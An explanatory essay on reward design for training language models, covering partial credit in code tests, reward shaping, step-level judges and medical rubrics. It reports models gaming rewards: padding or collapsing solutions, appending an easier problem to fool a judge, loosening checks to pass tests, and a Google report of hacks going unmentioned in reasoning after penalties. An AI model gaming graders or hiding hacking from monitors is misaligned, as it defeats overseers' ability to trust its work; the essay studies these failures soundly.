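The gains are about a point or less, but they all go in the same direction. GRPO's arithmetic helps explain why such a small reward could matter. The four bookings programs passed 10, 8, 3 and 3 of their ten tests. With the plain pass rate, dividing by the standard deviation gives the do-nothing function, which passed 8, an advantage of +0.65. With the smaller reward, its advantage is −0.50, because the full success now earns far more than the other programs. But if all the programs fail and each passes at least one test, the division cancels the factor of one tenth, and the advantages are the same as under the plain pass rate. The reward therefore behaves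 almost like a binary one when a group contains a success and like a pass rate when it doesn't. This would also explain why the results hardly changed when the team varied the factor from 0.05 to 0.20.

Partial credit may help mainly by compensating for invalid tests, rather than by rewarding progress on hard problems. Zhang and colleagues had kept only problems that the model solved in roughly 20% to 90% of attempts. Their manual inspection also found that about 10% of the tests that survived filtering were still invalid. If one of a problem's 40 tests is wrong, every correct program fails that test, and a binary reward can never reinforce a correct program for that problem. With partial credit, those programs have the highest scores in the group. The gain was largest with the unfiltered tests, as expected if invalid tests explain the benefit.

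### When doing nothing passes almost every test

Pass rates are more misleading when an agent edits existing software, because most of a project's tests check features that already work and only a few check the requested change. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu et al., 2026) describes a requested change to aiohttp, a Python networking library, where the untouched code passes 65 of 66 tests. The recorded agent first added a version check without importing a name it needed, which lowered the number of passing tests to 63. It then added the import and passed all 66.

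With a pass-rate reward, a successful change to this code earns 1/66 more than doing nothing, and a slip like the missing import earns 2/66 less. If an agent submits its first attempt, changing the code raises its expected reward only when its chance of success is above two thirds. With a binary reward, doing nothing earns 0, so any chance of success makes an attempt worthwhile.

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, on about 4,500 such requests. With the plain pass rate as the reward, its score on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-issue subset of SWE-bench, soon fell below its starting point and stayed there, so they stopped the run. Fixed difficulty weights like MiMo's also failed. Across many patches, the average penalty for breaking something was 3.71 times the average reward for real progress. Late in the pass-rate run, 58.3% of the positive advantage went to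 patches that left the pass rate unchanged. This is the clearest case of partial credit teaching a model an unsuccessful strategy, which was to avoid changing anything.

Tests that repeat each other also distort the score. In a request to pandas, a data-analysis library, nine tests covered three relevant behaviours and some that every patch got right. CodeLift, the team's method, groups tests that pass and fail on the same patches and counts each group once. It then gives more weight to groups that fewer distinct patches pass.

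| Behaviour | Tests | CodeLift weight | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecation warnings | 3 | 0.375 | Passes | Fails |
| Module namespace | 1 | 0.375 | Fails | Passes |
| Building data blocks | 1 | 0.25 | Fails | Passes |
| Behaviour all patches got right | 4 | 0 | Passes | Passes |
| **Pass rate** | | | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| **CodeLift score** | | | 0.375 | 0.625 |

Patch A gets one of the three behaviours right and has the higher pass rate because the tests check that behaviour three times.

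With these weights alone, the trained model solved 35.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 34.6% for the binary reward. On the Python part of SWE-bench Pro, which requires harder changes across several files, it solved 19.9%, compared with 16.5%. The full method, which also scores the code when the agent stops to test it, solved 38.3% of Verified and 20.2% of Pro. An adaptation of VeRPO's weights matched the binary reward on Verified and solved 19.5% of Pro. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the gap of about one point on Verified is weak evidence, but the larger gains on Pro are stronger evidence. They suggest that partial credit can beat a binary reward on real software if the score reflects distinct behaviours and not the number of tests.

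Mehta and colleagues avoided the aiohttp problem more simply, by counting only checks for the requested work and giving no reward if the agent broke existing features.

### Patches that resemble the right one

Some designers have measured progress without running any tests. Wei and colleagues rewarded similarity to the developers' fix because building working test environments for many thousands of projects is expensive. Their similarity score comes from a standard Python tool that doubles the number of matching characters and divides the result by the combined length of the two texts.

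Suppose the developer's fix for the bookings function contains the line `if start <= prev_end:`, so that touching bookings are merged. The scores below come from comparing two alternatives with that line only.

| Line | Works? | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| `if start < prev_end:` | No, it leaves touching bookings separate | 0.98 |
| `if not start > prev_end:` | Yes | 0.84 |

Even so, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct trained this way solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, the best result at the time for a model under 100 billion parameters. To get this result, the system wrote 500 candidate patches per issue and used tests to choose among them. In a simpler trial, where the model received the right files and had one attempt, it fixed 34.8% of issues. The original model fixed 5.4%, and a version trained on example solutions fixed 29.6%. Part of the gain over the original model came from formatting, since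 only 12.2% of that model's patches were in a usable format, compared with 95.6% after training.

Wei and colleagues also trained a copy that earned a reward only for reproducing the developers' patch exactly. It repaired fewer issues, and its average reward was still close to zero at the end of training. This compares partial credit with an almost unattainable target. The team didn't train a model with a binary reward based on tests, which would have accepted any working patch. They acknowledge that rewarding similarity may discourage a model from finding correct fixes that look different.

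Other work has found textual similarity less useful. According to *Satori-SWE* (2025), a string-matching reward reduced syntax errors but did not improve the model's reasoning. A learned reward model improved performance but introduced more syntax errors. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) recommends running the code wherever possible and never treating similarity as evidence of correctness.

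Many later software agents train on test results instead. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) lists DeepSWE, an agent that shares its name with the benchmark, whose only reward was for verified completion of the task. It also lists Qwen3-Coder, which learned by running code in 20,000 parallel environments. Xiaomi, which had used partial credit for contest problems in 2025, trained its next software agents with a binary test reward. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a group in which every attempt fails is simply left out of training. For some of the easier coding tasks, the reward is:

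```
reward = test result (0 or 1) × solution quality × quality of working habits
```

A failed attempt therefore gets no credit however good it looks, and the extra scores only separate one success from another. For the remaining coding tasks, a grading model compares the successful patches and shifts credit towards the better ones. Xiaomi graded successes because passing every test doesn't prove the work is good either. Models trained without the grader increasingly added code that hid errors or loosened checks to pass.

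*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) adds a graded score for how the agent behaved, but keeps that score small enough that every attempt that passes the tests still gets a higher reward than any attempt that fails.

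## Whether rewards for intermediate steps teach reasoning or only its appearance

Most rewards for code are based on the finished program or patch. A designer can also give credit for each milestone an agent reaches or each line of a proof that looks sound. Researchers gave simulated agents rewards of this kind long before language models, and studying why those rewards failed led to a theorem about which ones are safe.

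### A bicycle that went round in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. It learned to ride around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. On each lap it earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

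*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of seminar slides, illustrates the problem with a short track. Each move loses the agent 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. The designer then adds 3 points for every move in the right direction. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so going forward and back again gains 1 point. After just over 100 such trips, the agent has earned more than the goal is worth, and it does best by never finishing.

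Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of extra reward that avoids this. The designer gives every state of the task a potential, Φ, which is an estimate of progress, and rewards only changes in it:

```
extra reward for moving from state s to state s′  =  γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)
```

Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much a reward counts if it comes one move later. With no discount, γ is 1 and the extra reward is the change in potential. If the potential on the track rises by 3 with each place, a move forward gains 3 points and a move back loses 3. These cancel, so going forward and back still loses 2 points overall, as it did before the designer added the extra reward.

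The same cancellation happens over a whole attempt. If the attempt passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, the extra rewards add up to

```
[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T−1)]  =  Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)
```

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel. In the theorem, every ending, good or bad, is the same final state, with a potential of 0. The intermediate rewards therefore add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the attempt began, so they can't change which behavior is best.

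Suppose an agent must reach three milestones, each worth 0.2, before it can complete a task worth 1. It reaches all three and then fails the task.

| Event | Plain bonus | Potential afterwards | Potential-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First milestone | +0.2 | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| Second milestone | +0.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| Third milestone | +0.2 | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| Attempt ends in failure | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |
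| **Total** | **0.6** | | **0** |

If the agent completes the task instead, it earns 1.6 with plain bonuses and 1 with potential-based shaping.

The difference matters most when success is uncertain. Suppose a cautious strategy always reaches the three milestones and then fails, while a bold one completes the task 30% of the time and otherwise fails before the first milestone. With plain bonuses, the cautious strategy earns 0.6 and the bold one averages 0.3 × 1.6 = 0.48, so training favors the strategy that never succeeds. With potential-based shaping, the cautious strategy averages 0 and the bold one averages 0.3.

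### What the guarantee leaves out

If one failed attempt ends up with more credit than another that began in the same place, the added reward is not potential-based. Pass rates, staged credit and rubric points all give failed attempts lasting credit of this kind, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward that isn't potential-based may cause a worse policy to receive the most reward, unless the designer knows more about the task. This doesn't always happen. A full success still gets the highest pass rate, so a model that could succeed every time would still receive the most reward by succeeding.

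Potential-based shaping provides this protection but can also remove the learning signal from partial credit, most clearly in GRPO with one reward per output. Every output for a prompt starts from the same place, so shaping adds the same amount to each reward, and that amount cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group's average. Suppose four attempts all fail after reaching three, two, one and no milestones. Plain bonuses of 0.2 per milestone give them advantages of +0.3, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.3. With shaping, all four advantages are 0, so the model again learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails.

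Giving each step its own reward doesn't avoid this. Klassen points out that, for any policy, shaping lowers the value of a state and the value of every action in it by the same amount, Φ(s). An action's true advantage is the difference between these two values, so shaping doesn't change it. If the model fails whatever it does, every true advantage is still 0. Individual updates may be less noisy, but averaged over many samples, they don't favor one failure over another.

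Shaping is more useful for algorithms that learn to predict future rewards, because a good potential starts them closer to the right prediction. In one experiment Klassen describes, an agent had to collect numbered flags in order on a grid, and the potential rose with each flag. The ideal potential is the best achievable future reward from each state, but a designer who knew those values would already have solved most of the problem.

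The theorem also covers only which policy is best, not how fast a model finds it. Shang and colleagues showed that a reward can rank outputs correctly and still slow learning.

### From checking steps to rewarding them

In work on language models, the steps are usually lines of mathematical reasoning. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used grade-school maths problems to compare feedback on final answers with feedback on each step. The two methods led to similar numbers of wrong answers. But the researchers needed feedback on the steps, or a reward model that imitated it, to get sound reasoning behind the right answers.

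In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found that a process reward model was better at picking out correct solutions than a model trained only on final answers. They used it to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. The process reward model was also expensive to build. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reports that human annotators labelled 800,000 steps to cover only 12,000 problems.

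Training a model on step scores is riskier than using them to choose a solution, because the model can adapt to mistakes in the scoring. DeepSeek tried process reward models, which score individual steps, while developing DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained mainly with rewards for correct answers. Its 2025 report lists them among its unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to label steps reliably without people. It also expected the model being trained to exploit any learned reward model, and retraining the reward model to keep up would have complicated the process.

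Later experiments have shown that some of this hacking comes from the judge's mistakes and some from the arithmetic that turns step scores into a reward.

### Why adding up step scores goes wrong

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a process reward model on the OpenAI labels and used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 maths problems. They traced much of the hacking to the usual practice of valuing a step by adding its score to the scores of all later steps. DeepSeekMath also assigns step credit this way.

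The table shows an incorrect solution from training. The model analyzes the problem in the first three steps and tries to solve it in the other six.

| Step | Judge's score | Value when scores are added | Value when low scores dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, thinking | +0.97 | +2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2, thinking | +0.75 | +1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3, thinking | +0.99 | +0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4, solving | +0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
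| 5, solving | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6, solving | +0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7, solving | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8, solving | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9, solving | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

The judge's scores are reasonable, since the negative ones fall on the incorrect steps. But summing them makes thinking more likely and solving less likely, even where a solving step was sound. The easiest way for the model to raise its reward is to think and never solve anything. Summing also favors longer responses, because ten steps that score 0.5 each earn twice as much as five.

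Cheng and colleagues instead valued a solution by its worst step, as researchers often do when they use a process reward model to choose among finished solutions:

```
value of a step = lowest score in the solution,  up to and including the worst step
                  0,                             after the worst step
```

This suits mathematics, where one false step can invalidate a proof however many good steps surround it. Extra good steps no longer raise the total. In practice the team used a smooth version of the rule. It multiplies each score by a weight and then adds the results as usual:

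```
weight of a step = exp(−score / T) / sum of exp(−score / T) over all steps
```

Low scores get large weights, and a smaller T brings the result closer to the strict minimum. The last column of the table uses T = 1, which discourages all nine steps, as a reward for the final answer would, but discourages the first wrong step the most. For training, the team set T to 0.1, which gives the worst step even more influence.

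When scores were added together, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged about 30% on five maths benchmarks, below the original model's 39.5%. The model improved when trained with the worst-step rule.

| Reward during training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.5% | 38.6% | 33.5% |
| Correct final answer | 48.3% | 43.8% | 40.6% |
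| Worst-step scores | 49.3% | 45.6% | 40.3% |
| Worst-step scores, plus answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% | 47.6% | 43.3% |

Training with step scores alone worked about as well as training with an answer key, and combining the two worked better. The largest gain over the answer key alone was five points, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but most of it comes from AMC23, a benchmark of only 40 problems. Without AMC23, that model's lead shrinks to less than a point, while the other two models still lead by more than three. The team reported results from each model's best saved version, which inflates the scores of all the trained models.

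Step scores more clearly improved training speed, with models reaching the same accuracy on one of the benchmarks in about 30% as many training steps. However, the scores came from a judge trained on hundreds of thousands of human labels, which the answer-key runs did not use.

### Ways to please the judge without solving the problem

The worst-step rule delayed hacking but didn't end it. In every run that relied on the judge alone, the judge's scores eventually rose while the share of correct answers fell. In one run this happened at step 270. Cheng and colleagues describe three ways models gamed the step scores.

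- Thinking without solving. This is the failure in the table, and it came from adding up the scores.
- Putting everything into one step. It appeared when the team subtracted the average step reward of the other solutions from each step. Suppose that average is 0.1 and two solutions each have a total of 0.4. A two-step solution keeps 0.2, while an eight-step solution ends up at −0.4. The model learned to write a single enormous step, which defeats the purpose of checking steps. The team fixed this by using a baseline that doesn't depend on the number of steps.
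- Writing no steps at all. The model replied "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The judge reads from left to right and scores each step without knowing what follows, so it gave high scores to harmless remarks that led nowhere. Knowing the answers to a tenth of the problems was enough to keep this from taking over.

Training could still collapse even with an answer key. In a run with doubled step scores, Qwen2.5-7B trained normally for 360 steps, then began to produce long, repetitive responses that the answer checker still marked correct. Within five updates, its accuracy had collapsed. The team tried giving no reward to repetitive responses, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways that their detector missed.

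Rahman and colleagues used a more capable judge and ran into different problems. To avoid paying for human labels, they had Qwen3-32B check each solution 16 times, took a majority vote on every step, and trained a 14-billion-parameter judge on the results. The judge writes out its reasoning about each step before marking it correct or incorrect, then gives a verdict on the whole solution. They used this judge to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B without an answer key.

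One of their rewards gave direct partial credit for sound steps:

```
reward = 0.6 × verdict on the solution (0 or 1)  +  0.4 × share of steps marked correct
```

The reward that gave a failed solution 0.4 times its share of correct steps performed worst of the four designs tested, because the model learned to pad its solutions. For example, a failed solution with 19 steps, three of them wrong, earns 0.4 × 16/19 = 0.34. If the model splits the correct steps until there are 39 steps in total, still with three wrong, the solution earns 0.4 × 36/39 = 0.37. In a group where every solution fails, GRPO can strongly reinforce padding even when the gain is this small.

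The padding is visible in the model's solutions. After 80 training steps, it solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps. After 270, it took 39 steps to reach the same answer. One of the added steps only stated the need to understand the problem and its notation. Padding can't raise the score of a solution that the judge already rates as flawless, but the model had apparently learned to pad its solutions in general.

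Another design led the model to do the opposite and collapse its solutions into single steps. It gave each correct step a reward of 1/n, where n is the number of steps in the solution, and compared that reward with the average over all steps in the group. Suppose one correct solution has ten steps and another does the same work in one. The ten steps get 0.1 each and the single step gets 1, so the average is about 0.18. Every step of the longer solution is then below average, although nothing is wrong with it.

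The most damaging hack arose without partial credit, when the reward was 1 or 0 based on the judge's final verdict. The model learned to attempt the assigned problem and then add an easier one it could solve. In one case, it had to find how many minutes a walk takes. It answered 2.5 instead of 204, then multiplied a small matrix by −½, and the judge gave it full marks. With two of the judges the team tried, rewards reached the maximum within 50 to 100 training steps while test accuracy fell almost to zero.

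A rule stopped this by allowing rewards only for responses with exactly one final answer and no text after it. With that rule, training on the judge's verdict gave an average score of 47.4% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on the answer key.

The judge, though fallible, may have beaten rewards based on the correct answers because it could reject right answers that rest on bad reasoning. It also learned from the checks of a 32-billion-parameter model, so some of the gain may come from a larger model teaching a smaller one. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. A judge that marked each step without explaining its marks reached only 44.1%, which suggests that written explanations mattered more than having a mark for every step.

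The judge also had to be separate from the model being trained. When Rahman and colleagues rewarded the model for agreeing with the majority of its own 16 answers, it improved as fast as the answer-key run at first, but after about 150 steps it had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

### Steps as a condition for reward

The best of the four designs, which Rahman and colleagues call selective advantage, used step verdicts without adding any points for them. It reinforces only the steps that the judge marks correct in a successful solution, and discourages only those marked incorrect in a failed one. All other steps have an advantage of zero, so correct early steps in a failed solution are neither discouraged because of a later mistake nor reinforced. This design averaged 44.0% on three of the benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for the judge's verdict alone and 38% for the answer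 key.

Even this design needed a penalty to control the number of steps. Without one, solutions kept getting longer, and the judge flagged few of the errors in them. If it flags one of the 39 steps in a failed solution, training discourages only that step.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, checked reasoning steps without relying on a fallible judge. They generated arithmetic word problems from diagrams that record which quantities depend on which. For example, the number of animals in a zoo might depend on the number of elephants in a valley, and the problem might continue through many more operations. A program can check each step of a solution against the diagram to see whether the quantity, what it depends on and its value are correct.

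This allowed the team to compare rewards that differ in how they treat the steps. Suppose a problem requires 12 steps.

| Solution | Answer only | 20% answer, 80% steps | Answer, if every step is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, 12 steps right | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Right answer, 9 steps right | 1 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, 11 steps right | 0 | 0.73 | 0 |

The last column applies a stricter standard than an ordinary binary reward. It gives no partial credit, and it also rejects right answers that the model reached through faulty reasoning.

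Zhang and colleagues trained small models with 100 million parameters on problems with 11 to 14 operations and tested them on problems with 15 to 20. Rewards that checked the steps raised the success rate of single attempts by 4–5% over the answer-only reward. The mixture in the middle column gave the best balance between correct answers and consistent reasoning, and the strict reward also helped substantially. Models trained with step checks made fewer structural errors in their reasoning, such as leaving out a quantity the answer depends on.

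The test somewhat favors these rewards because it counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, and training on answers alone doesn't reward meeting that standard. The result is good evidence that checking steps improves the steps, but weaker evidence that it produces more right answers. The original models could already solve some of the training problems, so the experiment also doesn't show that step credit can get a model past a stage where every attempt fails.

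It does show that generous partial credit need not lead to padding. Under the mixed reward, a wrong answer could earn 0.73, far more than the 0.4 available in Rahman and colleagues' design. But the problem's diagram fixed the number of steps that counted, so writing extra steps earned nothing. The checker was a program that compared values, so a confident tone or tidy layout couldn't raise the score.

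Most reasoning has no such diagram, and under a strict rule that every step must pass, one mistake by the judge can reject a sound solution. When Rahman and colleagues labelled 788 steps themselves, their majority-vote labels matched their own on 89%. If a judge were right that often and its errors were independent, it would judge every step correctly in only 11% of 19-step solutions and 1% of 39-step solutions. Real errors probably cluster on hard steps, so the true figures would be higher, but the strict rule would still reject many sound solutions. This favors the strict reward where a program can check the steps and a more lenient one where only another model can.

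### When training changes what the model admits

A reward for reasoning acts on the written reasoning, which a model can sometimes change without changing what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives an example from Google, where a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has the details, in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

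During training, terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. The penalty was meant to reduce hacking itself too, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of cases in which the model hacked without mentioning it rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These percentages understate the change because the total also rose. If there were 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, a 26% rise would bring the total to 126, 46 of them unmentioned. Unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. This estimate is rough because the 26% refers to signs of hacking, not confirmed cases.

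Google also examined a comparable run in which the training process had no access to the reasoning, and the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. The pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the silence in the other run, although the evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any production model. Google's policy is not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning, because people who monitor the model may need to read it.

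The step rewards in the maths experiments differ in that they judge whether a line of algebra is correct, which a model can't fake just by leaving out a word. But a judge that rewards reasoning for looking careful, or marks it down for admitting a guess, gives the model the same incentive as Google's penalty did.

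## Whether easy rubric points can make up for missing the one that matters

Developers usually have no answer key for medical advice, essays and research reports, and no program that can check the reasoning, so many use a rubric instead. A judge model usually marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the share of the rubric's total weight that the answer earns.

Like a pass rate, a rubric score gives partial credit by adding up separate checks. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, uses a finer scale, with a judge scoring each criterion from 0 to 4. The weighted average of these scores makes up half of the reward, and the rest depends on formatting, citations and use of search.

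DeepSeek used rubrics to train one of the leading open models of 2026. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company first trained specialist models for separate domains, then trained a single model to imitate them. On tasks that are hard to verify, the specialists learned from rubrics. Each specialist judged its own answers and was also trained to judge better. Rahman and colleagues had found that a maths model rewarded for agreeing with itself learned to repeat one wrong answer, but DeepSeek also used a small set of human annotations. DeepSeek doesn't say how the judge combines the criteria, so findings about weighted sums may not apply here.

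*Kimi K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, combined checkable rewards with a rubric that the model used to critique its own answers. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026), which covers the successor model, highlights reinforcement learning but leaves it unclear whether Moonshot still used rubrics.

### Better coverage and worse advice

A weighted sum lets an answer make up for a serious omission with several minor points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines how much this matters in medicine. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B for 300 steps on medical questions, each with a rubric of roughly 30 criteria. They tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and gave the answers two scores:

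- Coverage is the score on criteria written for the individual question, the same kind of checklist that the model trained on.
- Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of consensus criteria, which played no part in training. They ask whether the answer gets the decision right for this user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0, averaged over three runs. Appropriateness also fell for the larger Qwen3-8B, from 62.5 to 29.5. Most of the drop came early. When the researchers repeated the 4B runs and tested them during training, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps.

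One HealthBench user wrote only "My baby has a fever." Under two consensus criteria, the model had to give suitably urgent advice that wasn't buried in text, and either request the missing details or cover the likely scenarios. The trained model wrote 10,890 characters and failed both criteria. In another case, it wrote 2,165 characters before first advising the user to call 911. Its answers averaged about 11,700 characters, up from 3,000 before training.

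Physicians wrote the criteria, but the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro applied them. On HealthBench's test of judges, it agreed with physicians nearly as well as the average physician did (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). It was less reliable on criteria about complex responses (0.45 against 0.57).

### Which changes earn points

The researchers also measured the incentive before any training. They took the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions, edited them in ways that resemble what trained models do, and recorded how the reward changed. The table shows the changes in points out of 100. "Grouped" and "ProRubric" are two versions of their fix.

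| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Grouped, same wording | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, a model could delete its most important advice, mention one more checklist item, and score about six points higher. Deleting the advice alone changed the reward no more than harmless rewording did. With about 30 criteria, the average criterion is worth only about three points, and the judge may not have given the original advice full credit.

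A model needs clinical reasoning to decide who should go to hospital, but it can add a reminder to drink fluids to almost any answer. If the right decision and the reminder earn the same number of points, training can raise the reward more easily by teaching the model to add reminders than by improving its decisions.

### Making points depend on each other

ProRubric, the proposed fix, sorts the criteria into two to five groups. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in that group. Each group also has a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's credit regardless of what else the answer contains.

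Suppose a rubric for the fever question has five equally weighted criteria. The critical one is met by saying when a baby with a fever needs urgent care. The other four are easy and are met by mentioning fluids, light clothing, rest and taking the baby's temperature. In the version with two groups, urgent care and temperature form one group and the other three form another.

| What the answer includes | Weighted sum | One group of five | Two groups | Two groups with a failure clause |
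|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent-care advice only | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The four easy points only | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| All five | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under the weighted sum, the answer that omits the critical advice scores four times as much as the answer that gives only that advice. Splitting the rubric into two groups reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it, because the answer without the critical advice still earns the full 0.6 for home care. In the last column, the home-care group has a failure clause against advice that could delay urgent care, which cancels the 0.6. Grouping also penalizes the brief answer that gives only the critical advice, which now earns nothing because it doesn't mention taking the temperature.

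Grouping rubric points changes how much the model gains by improving on each one. Suppose the model gives the urgent-care advice 20% of the time and makes each of the four easy points 90% of the time, all independently. Under the weighted sum, increasing any one of these rates by 10 percentage points raises the average reward by 0.02. With all five points in one group, the same improvement adds 0.066 for the urgent-care advice and only 0.015 for an easy point.

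Merging a rubric into a single group makes the reward binary, so the all-fail problem can return. When the researchers did this, all eight answers received the same reward in about two thirds of the sets. The model still learned and matched ProRubric on appropriateness, but its coverage was lower.

| Reward during training | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
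| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Grouped, same wording | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric with partial credit in each group | 35.1 | 36.3 | 11,500 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 33.5 | 36.9 | 9,600 |
| One overall score from 1 to 10 | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |

ProRubric beat the weighted sum on both measures, and on the fever question its answer was half as long and met both criteria. But its appropriateness score was still 17 points below the untrained model's. The untrained model scored high partly because its cautious answers leave out much of what is on the checklists, so there is some tradeoff.

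ProRubric did just as well when the judge could give a group of criteria partial credit on a four-level scale, so the results don't show that every criterion in a group must hold. A much simpler reward, in which the judge read the whole original checklist and gave the answer one score from 1 to 10, also did just as well. None of these rewards scores each small criterion separately and adds up the results. The harm seems to come from that practice rather than from partial credit itself, which some of the successful versions also gave.

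Points in one group can still make up for failure in another. One training question came from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric turned the question's 32 criteria into four groups, covering emergency advice (59 points), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). An answer that fails on emergency advice but meets the other three groups earns 174 of 233 points, or 0.75.

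A gate on essential criteria avoids this. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) labels each criterion essential or additional. If an answer fails any essential criterion, or only partly meets two or more of them, its whole reward is 0. Otherwise it receives the ordinary weighted sum. In the fever example, an answer with only the four easy points would earn 0, while one with only the urgent-care advice would still earn 0.2. Changing the weights in a sum can't achieve this. Even if the critical criterion counted three times as much as each of the others, the four easy points would still earn 4/7, or 0.57, against 0.43 for the critical advice alone.

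Yu and colleagues at Huawei trained a 30-billion-parameter model on questions about images and tested it on 15 benchmarks. With three sets of training data, the model averaged 77.7%, 78.1% and 78.2% under their method, compared with 76.4%, 76.4% and 77.4% when the reward checked only the final answer. The gains are evidence for the whole method, not for the gate alone, because the method also used programs to check some criteria and hid the image from the judge so that it couldn't work out an answer the model hadn't given.

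### Other explanations for the fall

Longer answers are an obvious possible explanation, since the consensus criteria penalize buried advice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this and several others while keeping the weighted sum.

- Length. Halving the maximum length made answers 42% shorter, but appropriateness rose only from 26.0 to 27.1. The shortened answers still averaged 6,800 characters, more than twice the untrained model's length, so this doesn't completely rule length out.
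- The judge that scored the tests. GPT-5.6-luna, from a different company, ranked the models in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A judge related to the one used in training also recorded a fall in appropriateness, though a smaller one (from 78.0 to 69.8).
- Weights. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and removing the weight from duplicates and formatting left appropriateness at 25.3.
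- Drift from the original model. A strong KL penalty brought appropriateness back to 49.3. But coverage reached only 28.4, because the model had learned little.
- The data. The researchers also trained the model to copy responses that had scored well on rubrics from the same collection. Its appropriateness rose to 66.3, above the untrained model's.

The two rewards produced more clearly different results under a weaker KL penalty. The model trained with the weighted sum scored 27.7 on coverage and 27.9 on appropriateness, while the one trained with ProRubric scored 30.5 and 48.0. Changing how the criteria combine therefore let the model learn something while losing much less appropriateness.

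The model trained to copy good responses had about the same coverage as ProRubric and far higher appropriateness. But it lost 5.7 points on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and 5.1 on a set of hard science questions, while ProRubric lost almost nothing on MedQA and gained on the science questions. For medical advice alone, copying good responses worked better than any of the rubric rewards in these tests.

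### Where adding up points works

Outside medicine, weighted sums look much better. The researchers trained separate models for medicine, science, dialogue and writing and tested them on seven benchmarks. The weighted sum raised the 4B model's average score from 39.2 to 45.6. ProRubric reached 46.9, so most of the improvement over the untrained model didn't depend on the repair. On ResearchQA, which tests how thoroughly a model covers a scientific literature, the weighted sum scored 62.9 and ProRubric 61.1. A reward for each additional item closely matches what a user wants from an exhaustive survey.

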